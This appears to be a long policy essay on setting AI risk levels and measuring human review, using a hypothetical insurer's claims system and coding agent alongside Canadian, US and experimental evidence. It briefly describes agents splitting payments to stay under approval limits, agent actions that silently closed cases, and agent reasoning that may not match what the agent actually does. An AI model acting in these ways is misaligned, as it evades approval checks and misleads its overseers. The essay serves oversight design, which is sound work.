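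Departments find their level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool, updated in May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, including 52 for questions about the impact on people and 55 for questions about data. It converts the total into a percentage.

Adding up points can hide a severe impact. A system with the worst answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%. That puts it in Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. This is an extreme case, since a real system would almost certainly get some points for its data and algorithm, but it would still need 35 more points from the other questions to reach Level III.

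The tool also has 41 questions about mitigation, such as consultation, privacy and how appeals are handled. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. A system with 88 risk points would fall from 52% to 44%, and so from Level III to Level II. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises a model that combines a raw impact score with a mitigation score in this way, because its method for setting and combining the scores is unclear. Good privacy practices are valuable, but they don't make a wrongful refusal of benefits less serious for the person refused.

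### The US category of high-impact AI

The US federal government uses a single category, high-impact AI, instead of four levels. On 3 April 2025, the director of its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which encourages agencies to adopt AI. According to *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

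Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to such uses, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, human oversight, and remedies or appeals. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

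Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* reports that the memorandum's health examples include the control of health insurance costs and underwriting. The memorandum doesn't bind private insurers, but the example suggests how OMB would see the claims system. The words "principal basis" leave more room for argument than Canada's scope rule, which covers any system that contributes to the decision. The insurer could say that the recommendation is one of several things a reviewer considers.

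M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden-era memorandum that had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. The Federation of American Scientists sees a growing risk of fragmented governance across federal agencies, with uneven protection for the people affected. A company that copies the US definition should also check which memorandum currently applies, because a new one can replace it without a vote in Congress.

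### Influence and consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a framework that deals directly with the "principal basis" problem, though no government has imposed it. They rate a system's influence, meaning how much weight its output has compared with other evidence, as low, medium or high. They rate the consequence of a wrong decision on the same scale, considering the severity of the harm, its probability and whether anybody could detect the error in time. A three-by-three table combines the two ratings.

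In their examples, an AI system that recommends whether to approve bank loans is high risk because it has high influence and high consequence. A system that predicts which students will struggle has high influence but medium consequence, so its risk is medium-high. Appointment scheduling at a clinic has medium influence and low consequence, so its risk is low-medium. The risk level then determines the form of human oversight.

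The insurer's claims system would get the same rating as the loan system. The table gives equal weight to a system's influence and the stakes of the decision, so a system with low influence over a life-or-death decision gets the same "medium" as one with complete control over something trivial. A team that wants a lower level can get it just by saying that reviewers consider plenty of other evidence, and the three worked examples don't show how an outsider would check that claim.

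### Six factors for setting a level

The schemes use different words for many of the same concerns. The insurer can reduce them to six factors, each rated from 1 to 4:

- **Severity:** How bad is the worst harm that could plausibly follow from an error?
- **Reversibility:** How hard would it be to repair the harm? Nobody can unsend a memo with a wrong date, but a correction solves the problem.
- **Number of people:** How many could one fault affect before somebody stops it? A tired reviewer may misread one file, while a faulty rule in the claims system affects every similar claim.
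- **Influence:** How far does the output determine the result?
- **Speed:** How soon does the output take effect?
- **Difficulty of detection:** Would anybody notice the error in time? Patients often complain about wrongful denials but have no reason to report a wrongful approval.

Averaging such ratings, as many companies would be tempted to do, can hide a severe risk. Suppose a company scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5. A system that could kill someone but probably won't gets 5 and 1, while a system that regularly causes moderate inconvenience gets 3 and 3. Both average 3. Multiplying the ratings is worse, because the first system scores 5 and the second scores 9. Likelihood is also the rating a team knows least about before launch, so the team can easily be too optimistic about it.

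A stricter rule sets the risk level by the highest-rated factor. The system that could kill someone then goes in the top level, however low it rates on factors such as data or speed.

The strict rule puts too many workflows in the top level. If each workflow has a 20% chance of getting the top rating on each of six independent factors, about 74% of workflows will get at least one top rating. In practice the ratings tend to rise together, so the share would be lower, but it could still be large. A drafting assistant whose users copy its text word for word has high influence, so the strict rule would put its memos in the same level as the insurer's denials. Over-classification also takes review time away from dangerous cases, as would happen if the insurer reviewed every approval as closely as its denials.

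A reasonable compromise is to let only the first three factors, which describe the harm, set the level. The other three describe how easily an error gets through, and they can raise the level but not lower it. With the same 20% chance, about 49% of workflows would get a top rating on at least one of the three harm factors. That is still a lot, so the insurer would need to describe in writing what deserves a 4 and reserve it for harm such as death, lasting injury or large losses that it can't recover. Its clause could read:

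The highest rating for severity, reversibility or number of people sets the workflow's risk level, from 1 to 4. If at least two of influence, speed and difficulty of detection are rated 3 or 4, the level rises by one, but not above Level 3. A workflow that influences a significant decision about a person is at least Level 2. Raters score the workflow as if nobody reviews its output.

The last sentence addresses the problem Green identified by preventing the insurer from justifying a lower level by citing a reviewer it hasn't tested. The limit at Level 3 reserves the top level for workflows where the harm itself is extreme.

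### Who assigns the level

The team that runs a workflow usually knows it best. Claims managers, for example, know which denials delay surgery and what happens on a busy Friday. But the team also has the most to gain from a low risk level, because a high one means more reviewers, a slower launch and more paperwork. It can get a low level without lying, by describing the system as "decision support" or by rating the harm of an average error when the form asks about the worst one.

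A risk or compliance department has the opposite incentive. It is likely to be blamed for an accident but not for a useful system that never launched, so it may rate too many systems as high-risk. It may also miss a danger that anyone who handles claims would recognise.

In Canada, the department that wants a system does the assessment itself and must publish the results. Outside experts must review systems at Level II and above, and the 2024 proposal would have them review the assessment too. Level I systems don't need outside review, so a department that wrongly places a system there can skip the experts who might have noticed the mistake. Departments are also told to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team that never checked whether its decisions are reversible could therefore score lower than one that found they weren't.

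The insurer can avoid both problems by reversing the rule on unknown answers and checking a sample of low ratings:

The workflow's owner proposes a level and gives a written reason for each rating. If an answer is unknown, the owner uses the highest rating until there is evidence for a lower one. Someone outside the owner's reporting line, whose pay does not depend on the launch, then assigns the level. Each quarter, that person re-rates a random sample of Level 1 and Level 2 workflows without seeing the original ratings.

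The person who assigns the risk level will sometimes be wrong, so the review board should be able to change the level. Rating the sample blind also shows how often two people choose the same level. If they often disagree, the insurer should rewrite its definitions before blaming anyone for gaming them.

### Levels for an agent's actions

A single level suits the claims system because it does much the same thing all day, but the coding agent may read a file, run a test and change live payment software within an hour. If the insurer put the whole agent in Level 4, an engineer would be back to approving every harmless step. Level 1 would suit most of the agent's work but would let the change to the payment software go through unchecked.

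In its guide to agentic AI, the Government of Canada says the design should include a human confirmation step for each action that changes a system's state, by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. An action is exempt only if its expected impact is demonstrably low and it is trivial to reverse. Both conditions matter because a one-dollar payment may be minor but hard to recover, and changing every customer's address may cause chaos before it is reversed, even if reversing it is easy.

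Rating each action can also miss risks, because steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. The guide describes a service agent that was meant only to draft replies and route cases. In the ticketing system, some of those actions could automatically mark a case as closed, so clients got incomplete service during a busy period. Someone who rated "draft a reply" by its name would have called it safe. An agent could also split a large payment into 50 small ones, each below the limit for approval.

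Agents therefore need both kinds of level. A level for the whole system determines who must approve its launch and which permissions it may ever have, while a level for each action determines when it must stop and ask. The insurer's clause could say:

> An agent's system level is the highest level of any action its permissions allow. Each type of action also has its own level, based on everything the action can trigger and the combined effect of repeated or related actions. Calling another agent does not lower a task's level. If the company does not control the other agent, a person must approve any commitment that the company cannot reverse.

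This gives engineers a reason to remove permissions. If the coding agent can't reach the live payment software, its system level drops, and the insurer can check that from the agent's settings without relying on anyone's estimate of likelihood.

### The insurer's three workflows

Applied to the insurer, the clauses divide three systems into seven entries.

| Work | Main reason | Level |
|---|---|---|
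| Drafting internal memos | Small harm that a correction repairs | 1 |
| Approving a claim | Small harm to the patient, but the payment goes out quickly and errors are hard to notice | 2 |
| Denying a routine claim | Delayed treatment is serious and difficult to repair | 3 |
| Denying urgent or life-sustaining treatment | The patient could die or suffer lasting injury | 4 |
| Coding agent: reading files and testing in isolation | No effect outside the test environment | 1 |
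| Coding agent: changing an internal reporting tool | Moderate disruption that engineers can undo | 2 |
| Coding agent: releasing a change to the payment software | One fault can misdirect thousands of transfers | 4 |

The claims system's outputs fall into three levels because their possible effects on patients differ so much. Splitting them up creates a new risk, since something has to identify the urgent denials. If the claims system does this itself, it could mistakenly send a cancer patient's denial to Level 3. The sorting step therefore needs to be Level 4 too, unless the insurer instead uses a simple list of treatments and lets any doctor mark a claim as urgent.

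These risk levels should not be permanent. Canada's departments complete their assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then review it on a schedule. Under the scope guide, better analytical capabilities, a new group of clients or use for another service count as significant changes that require a new assessment. Security patches, routine maintenance, a move to different hosting and retraining that leaves the system's capabilities much the same don't count. For agents, the government also counts changes to tools, data sources, permissions and the relevant law as significant.

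These triggers mostly depend on someone deciding to change something, so they could miss drift and harm that emerges slowly. The insurer's clause should include signs from daily use as well:

The owner requests a new rating before any change to the system's purpose, users, data, tools, permissions or underlying model, and at least once a year. The owner also requests one within five working days if an error causes serious harm, if successful appeals double within a month, or if staff start using an output for a decision the current rating does not mention. Until the new rating is complete, the workflow follows the rules for the next higher risk level.

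## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The insurer rates its workflows as if nobody reviewed their output, because nobody has yet shown how many errors its reviewers would catch. Many organisations depend on reviewers to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Recent experiments support Green's doubts about reviewers, but the results vary so much that neither his expectation nor the more hopeful one behind risk-based review holds for every task.

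### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a reliable system breaks down. They had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, then deliberately made it worse. It correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction.

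Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, so they must have rejected some good advice. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The unassisted answers came from half of the participants, chosen at random, who had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. These answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment.

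In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a correct answer meant rejecting its advice. Participants did this 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 52% for those who had to judge before seeing the AI's advice and 65% for those who saw the advice first.

Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 reported that it had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

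A physician in a clinic can examine the patient and might catch errors that these participants couldn't. Real systems also rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, so the AI's falling accuracy may not explain the whole result. On the other hand, participants worked in a quiet room without the interruptions and time pressure of a hospital.

If an update made the insurer's claims system deny valid claims, each nurse would see only her own 24 denials a day and might well miss the pattern. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to notice such failures, because they can track results across many cases.

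### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

Schlicker and colleagues hid the AI's decline from participants, but Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre told theirs about the AI's fault in advance. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

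About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so the researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

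The advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and also against Italians. Frequent disagreement with a system therefore doesn't show that reviewers are correcting its faults, because they may be rejecting the wrong recommendations.

This experiment doesn't show how often reviewers catch AI errors, because the discriminatory AI wasn't making errors in the ordinary sense. It predicted performance slightly better than the fair AI on the researchers' data, and the professionals earned more by choosing strong performers. Many workplaces have the same conflict between fairness and performance. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when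 to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends clear guidelines on overriding and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Their decisions mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when that bias was moderate.

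### Automation bias, vigilance and lost skill

Psychologists studied these problems in aviation and industry long before language models existed. In her 1983 account of the "ironies of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the experience they need to step in when the machine fails (recounted in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026).

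Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as a nurse does when she confirms a wrongful denial because the claims system recommended it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a wrongful approval that nobody examines. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their limited attention.

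Dratsch and colleagues measured the bias in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated, and a real product might make fewer or less convincing errors.

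Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians completed 20 hours of AI training, and half of them then got ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The errors misled these physicians even though they were free to ignore the AI. All 44 had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

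People also become less vigilant when errors are rare. Suppose one in ten of the denials the claims system recommends is wrong. A nurse who reviews 24 denials a day will get two or three wrong ones, so she has good reason to keep looking. If the vendor improves the system so that only one denial in 200 is wrong, she will get a wrong one about every eight working days. After a week of correct denials, searching carefully for a mistake will feel like wasted effort.

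A better system can still be safer overall. If it makes 1.2 wrongful denials a day and reviewers catch only 25% of them, about one a day reaches a patient, compared with about five when the system makes 24 and reviewers catch 80%. But the better system's reviewers stop only about one wrongful denial every three days, so the insurer would be mistaken to credit them with the improvement.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in which endoscopists detected fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI after they had got used to working with it. Other changes at the hospitals might explain part of the drop. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." If the insurer's reviewers stop deciding claims themselves, they may no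 longer be able to judge the system's recommendations after a few years.

### Reviewing code and text written by AI

Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment on how review fails. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the Python programming language to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that visibly failed the automatic checks in another two, and code with a hidden fault that the checks missed in the last two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

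Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where a fault remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond what was compulsory, but in 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would have seemed sensible but revealed nothing, whereas testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

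Even a good test didn't always lead to a fix. In five cases participants produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it, and in another four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. Almost all of this work would have complied with a policy that only required reviewers to "test the output".

Coding agents also take actions that may leave no trace in the finished code, such as reading a file that contains passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so telling people about the danger may not make them more careful. The results are self-reported, and the sample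 wasn't meant to represent all developers.

Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with AI agents. In 80 of the 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any command hidden inside the script. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

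Reviewers of AI-written text miss errors too. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Four of the drafts contained errors. Physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits, Epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

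In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives, where the AI had overlooked something. A reviewer who reads a summary of a medical file has the same difficulty noticing omissions, because the summary doesn't show what was left out.

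### Where people and AI do better together

Human review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably partly because clinicians can often compare a note with what they remember saying. Many speech recognition mistakes also produce sentences that make no sense, so they are probably easier to spot than a language model's mistakes, which tend to read well.

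People and AI can also find more together than people do alone. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that Chang and colleagues (2025) found radiologists with AI detected 13.8% more breast cancers than those without it. A large Swedish mammography trial had a similar result. But these results measure the combined performance of the radiologist and the AI, which can improve because the AI notices tumours the radiologist would have missed, even if the radiologist rarely corrects the AI.

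The evidence on programming is mixed. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 people and found only marginal differences. Asare and colleagues tested 25 and found that an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems.

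Schlicker and colleagues also cite a review of many such experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, presumably because people could tell when to ignore it. As AI systems overtake human experts at more tasks, fewer tasks will meet this condition.

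People can also use AI too little. At a large health system in New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the replies that an AI drafted for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The system drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of the messages never got a reply, so the low rate doesn't show that the professionals were catching errors.

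### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to keep people from being drawn towards an AI's answer is to make them commit to their own first. Researchers call measures like this cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, although *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people liked them less than interfaces that took less effort.

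Schlicker and colleagues expected the same benefit for heart sounds and didn't find it. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so every participant who switched to its answer there gave up a correct one. The second look may have helped little because participants only heard the same recording again, along with the opinion of a system they believed to be 96% accurate. They also became less confident in their first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers stayed about as accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

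This doesn't prove that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people, individual results varied widely, and the two groups performed about equally well over the whole experiment. Judging first may help when reviewers can look for more evidence after a disagreement, but do little when they can only choose between their own opinion and the machine's.

Judging first also records what reviewers would have decided without the AI. An organisation needs this record to find out whether the AI makes reviewers better or worse. The practice may also help reviewers keep their skills, but it adds time to every case.

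The insurer's nurses see only denials, so they know what the system recommended before they open a file. To hide the recommendation, the insurer would first have to mix in some claims that the system recommends approving. Adding 60 of these a day to the 240 denials would cut the time for each case from 20 minutes to 16.

### Why detection rates differ

| Experiment | What people checked | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs caught |
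|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Classifications of heart sounds | 50%, rising to 100% in the last block | 58% in the last block |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Short Python programs | 67%, half of them with hidden faults | 39% of hidden faults |
| *EduPanel* | Assessments of teaching videos | About 25% | 44% |
| Biro and colleagues | Draft replies to patients | 22% | 25–35% |

In all four experiments, more than a fifth of the AI's outputs were wrong. Many companies would refuse to use a system with that error rate, so their reviewers will meet errors less often and may be less alert. The detection rates in the table could therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence of this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task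 came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

The rates could also be too low, because mistakes in an experiment hurt nobody. One of the programmers said they would have checked a high-stakes task more carefully.

Expertise usually helps reviewers catch errors. Beginners in the Python experiment fixed 17% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a nurse who knows how to decide a claim will review better than someone who knows the claims system well. But experience didn't affect the results for heart sounds, and even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

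Feedback may help too. After the first three Python tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants targeted their checks better, though they were no more likely to check. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from suspicion, since one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Feedback may help less in medicine, since Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

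*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), a study of 272 participants, found that showing people how an AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. A nurse would therefore learn little from hearing that the claims system is 96% accurate. She might learn much more from knowing that reviewers had reversed nine of its last 20 denials of a particular back operation.

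Access to independent evidence may explain much of the remaining difference. People can check a draft against their own memory or a calculation against a known answer, but the participants who classified heart sounds had only the recording. According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking its answer easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases. The insurer's nurses have the medical file, which helps only if they read it. If they read an AI summary instead, they may be checking one of the system's mistakes against another it made in the summary.

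Checking against evidence takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the Python tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time might not be why they caught it, because people who have found something suspicious take longer.

### Measuring detection in each workflow

The insurer can't take its detection rate from any of these experiments. Even among the short Python tasks, participants fixed from 8% to 75% of the hidden faults, depending on the task. If 24 of the insurer's denials are wrong each day, its reviewers would stop about two at the lower rate and 18 at the higher. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most oversight experiments use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

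This evidence supports Green's demand for proof that human review works more than it supports his expectation that reviewers will fail. Reviewers can be good at catching errors, but an organisation has no basis for assuming that its own reviewers are. People who would limit human approvals need proof too, because a reviewer who sees only five unusual requests a day might still judge them badly.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. In the heart-sound experiment, participants failed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad. An organisation that measures only one of the two can therefore miss a failure. The insurer's clause could say:

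> The company does not count human review as a control on errors in a workflow until the workflow's owner has measured how well it works there. A result from another workflow does not count. The test uses the same reviewers, screens, information and time per case as normal work. It includes correct outputs, wrong outputs and outputs that leave out something important. The owner reports the share of errors that reviewers caught, the share of correct outputs they rejected, and the accuracy of the system alone, the reviewers alone and both together.

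The insurer would have to test routine and urgent denials separately, since the nurses may be good at reviewing one and poor at the other. It could repeat the test later with seeded errors, as the nurses get used to the system and the system changes.

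## How deep review must be at each risk level

A nurse who opens a denied claim needs to know both that it is Level 3 and whether to skim the file, compare it with the claims system's reasons or decide the claim herself.

Some policies specify review precisely only for low-risk uses. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), the reviewer of a low-risk internal document scans it and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. For higher-risk uses, Oregon asks for more detailed review requirements but leaves each project to define them. An oversight policy should give most of its detail to the higher-risk uses.

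### Five depths of review

Suppose a patient asks her insurer to pay for back surgery, which it covers only if she has tried physiotherapy first. She has, and a letter on page 31 of her file confirms it, but the claims system misses the letter and recommends a denial. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends partly on the depth of review.

The shallowest depth is logging only. The system stores the claim, the recommendation and the software version, the denial goes out, and nobody looks at the log unless something goes wrong. If the patient appeals, staff can use the log to find out what happened and search for other patients with the same problem. Logging doesn't prevent errors by itself, so it suits work such as memos, where mistakes do little harm and a colleague will probably notice them.

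In sampled checks, a reviewer examines a share of the cases after they are finished. If the insurer sampled 5% of denials, this patient's claim would have a one-in-twenty chance of being reviewed, and only after the denial letter had been sent. Sampling works better for faults that repeat. If the system misses physiotherapy letters in every back claim, several of those claims will soon turn up in the sample.

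A source check happens before the output takes effect. The reviewer opens the medical file and looks for evidence on each reason the system gave. A nurse who gets to page 31 will catch the error. If the file is complete, a source check can reveal facts the system got wrong or left out. It helps less with questions of judgment, such as whether three weeks of physiotherapy was a serious attempt, because the nurse already knows the system's answer and may look in the file for support for it.

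Judging first removes that influence, because the nurse reads the file and records her own decision before she sees the recommendation. Experimental results differ on how much this improves the final decision. She can still make the same mistake as the system. If she stops at page 20, she will also conclude that the patient never tried physiotherapy, and her agreement with the system will look reassuring. Judging first also works only for tasks a person can do unaided, which rules out work such as finding a fraud pattern across millions of payments.

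At the deepest level, two people decide independently, and neither sees the other's answer until both have recorded one. This catches lapses of attention and makes it harder for one careless or dishonest reviewer to do damage, but it misses errors that both reviewers share. If the insurer taught all its nurses the same wrong reading of the terms of cover, two of them will confidently agree on a wrongful denial.

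### Evidence from outside the system

The three deepest kinds of review depend on evidence that the system didn't produce. If two nurses read only the system's summary, which leaves out the physiotherapist's letter, the second nurse would double the staff time and catch very little more.

An easily understood explanation can make human review less accurate. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A plausible explanation may make reviewers feel that they have already checked the recommendation.

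As Reid and colleagues point out, an AI agent's written reasoning similarly may not match the strategy the agent acts on, although it remains one of the best tools for understanding what an agent is doing. The engineer who reviews the coding agent can use its notes to find her way around a change, but she should judge the change by reading the code and running a test that the agent didn't write.

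Oregon recommends systems that give clear citations and traceable sources. These save time because following a link to the right page is quicker than searching through 60 pages. But citations lead reviewers only to the passages the system used, so they won't lead to the physiotherapist's letter, which it didn't use. The insurer could require reviewers to search the file for evidence in favour of the claim before they confirm a denial.

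### What ten reviewers can check

Suppose a source check takes 12 minutes, and each of the insurer's 10 reviewers spends six hours of an eight-hour working day on reviews and the rest on breaks, phone calls and training. The insurer then has 60 hours of review time a day, enough for 300 checks.

| Plan | Hours needed per day | Fits into 60 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,200 claims | 240 | No |
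| Check all 240 denials | 48 | Yes, with 12 hours left |
| Check all 240 denials and 60 approvals | 60 | Yes |
| Have two people check every denial | 96 | No |

If the insurer spread its 60 hours over all 1,200 claims, the nurses would have three minutes for each, a quarter of the time a source check takes. They could not comply with a policy that required a source check of every claim. They can check all 240 denials in 48 hours and use the remaining 12 hours to check 60 of the 960 approvals, or 6.25%.

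An insurer that wants more review than this could hire 30 more reviewers and check every claim. It can't cut the volume the way the coding agent can by proposing fewer changes, because patients will keep sending 1,200 claims a day and slower processing would only build up a backlog.

The insurer could also narrow what the AI does. It might bar the system from recommending denial of claims below a certain amount, and pay those claims instead. If 80 of the 240 daily denials are that small, this frees 16 hours of review, enough to check 80 more approvals. The insurer would pay some invalid claims, but it would know roughly how much that costs.

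Many organisations will be tempted to leave the policy unchanged and let reviewers spend fewer minutes on each case. This can happen without anyone approving it or even noticing, which is a good reason to include the calculation of minutes per case in the policy.

### What a sample of approvals misses

If 2% of the approvals are wrong, the system makes about 19 wrongful approvals a day. A random sample of 60 will contain about one on average, so about 18 would go through even if the reviewers made no mistakes. Most of these cost the insurer money, and a few could lead to treatment that the patient would have been better off without.

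The sample is more useful for measuring the problem. Over 20 working days, reviewers check 1,200 approvals. If they find 24 errors, the insurer can estimate that between about 1.3% and 3% of its approvals are wrong, or more if reviewers overlook some. The sample also gives some warning of new faults. If an update causes five wrongful approvals a day, there is a 28% chance that the first day's sample includes at least one, and an 80% chance that at least one is sampled by the end of the fifth day. Reviewers will probably miss a fault that occurs once a month.

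These figures hold only for a random sample. If reviewers pick the largest claims, they may prevent bigger losses but will learn nothing about the small ones, which a fraudster might prefer. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, suggests that organisations fix a sampling rate for their decision logs, such as 10%, and include both positive and negative outcomes. For the insurer's approvals, 10% would be 96 a day. Reviewers with 12 hours available would have seven and a half minutes for each, so the insurer would need another seven hours or have to accept a shallower check.

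### Workload quotas and busy days

The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess their own oversight. It covers whether each operator has a maximum workload per shift and whether operators are free of other tasks while overseeing a system. It also recommends compulsory "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. A nurse who has just refused a dying patient's last treatment option may not be ready to judge the next file fairly.

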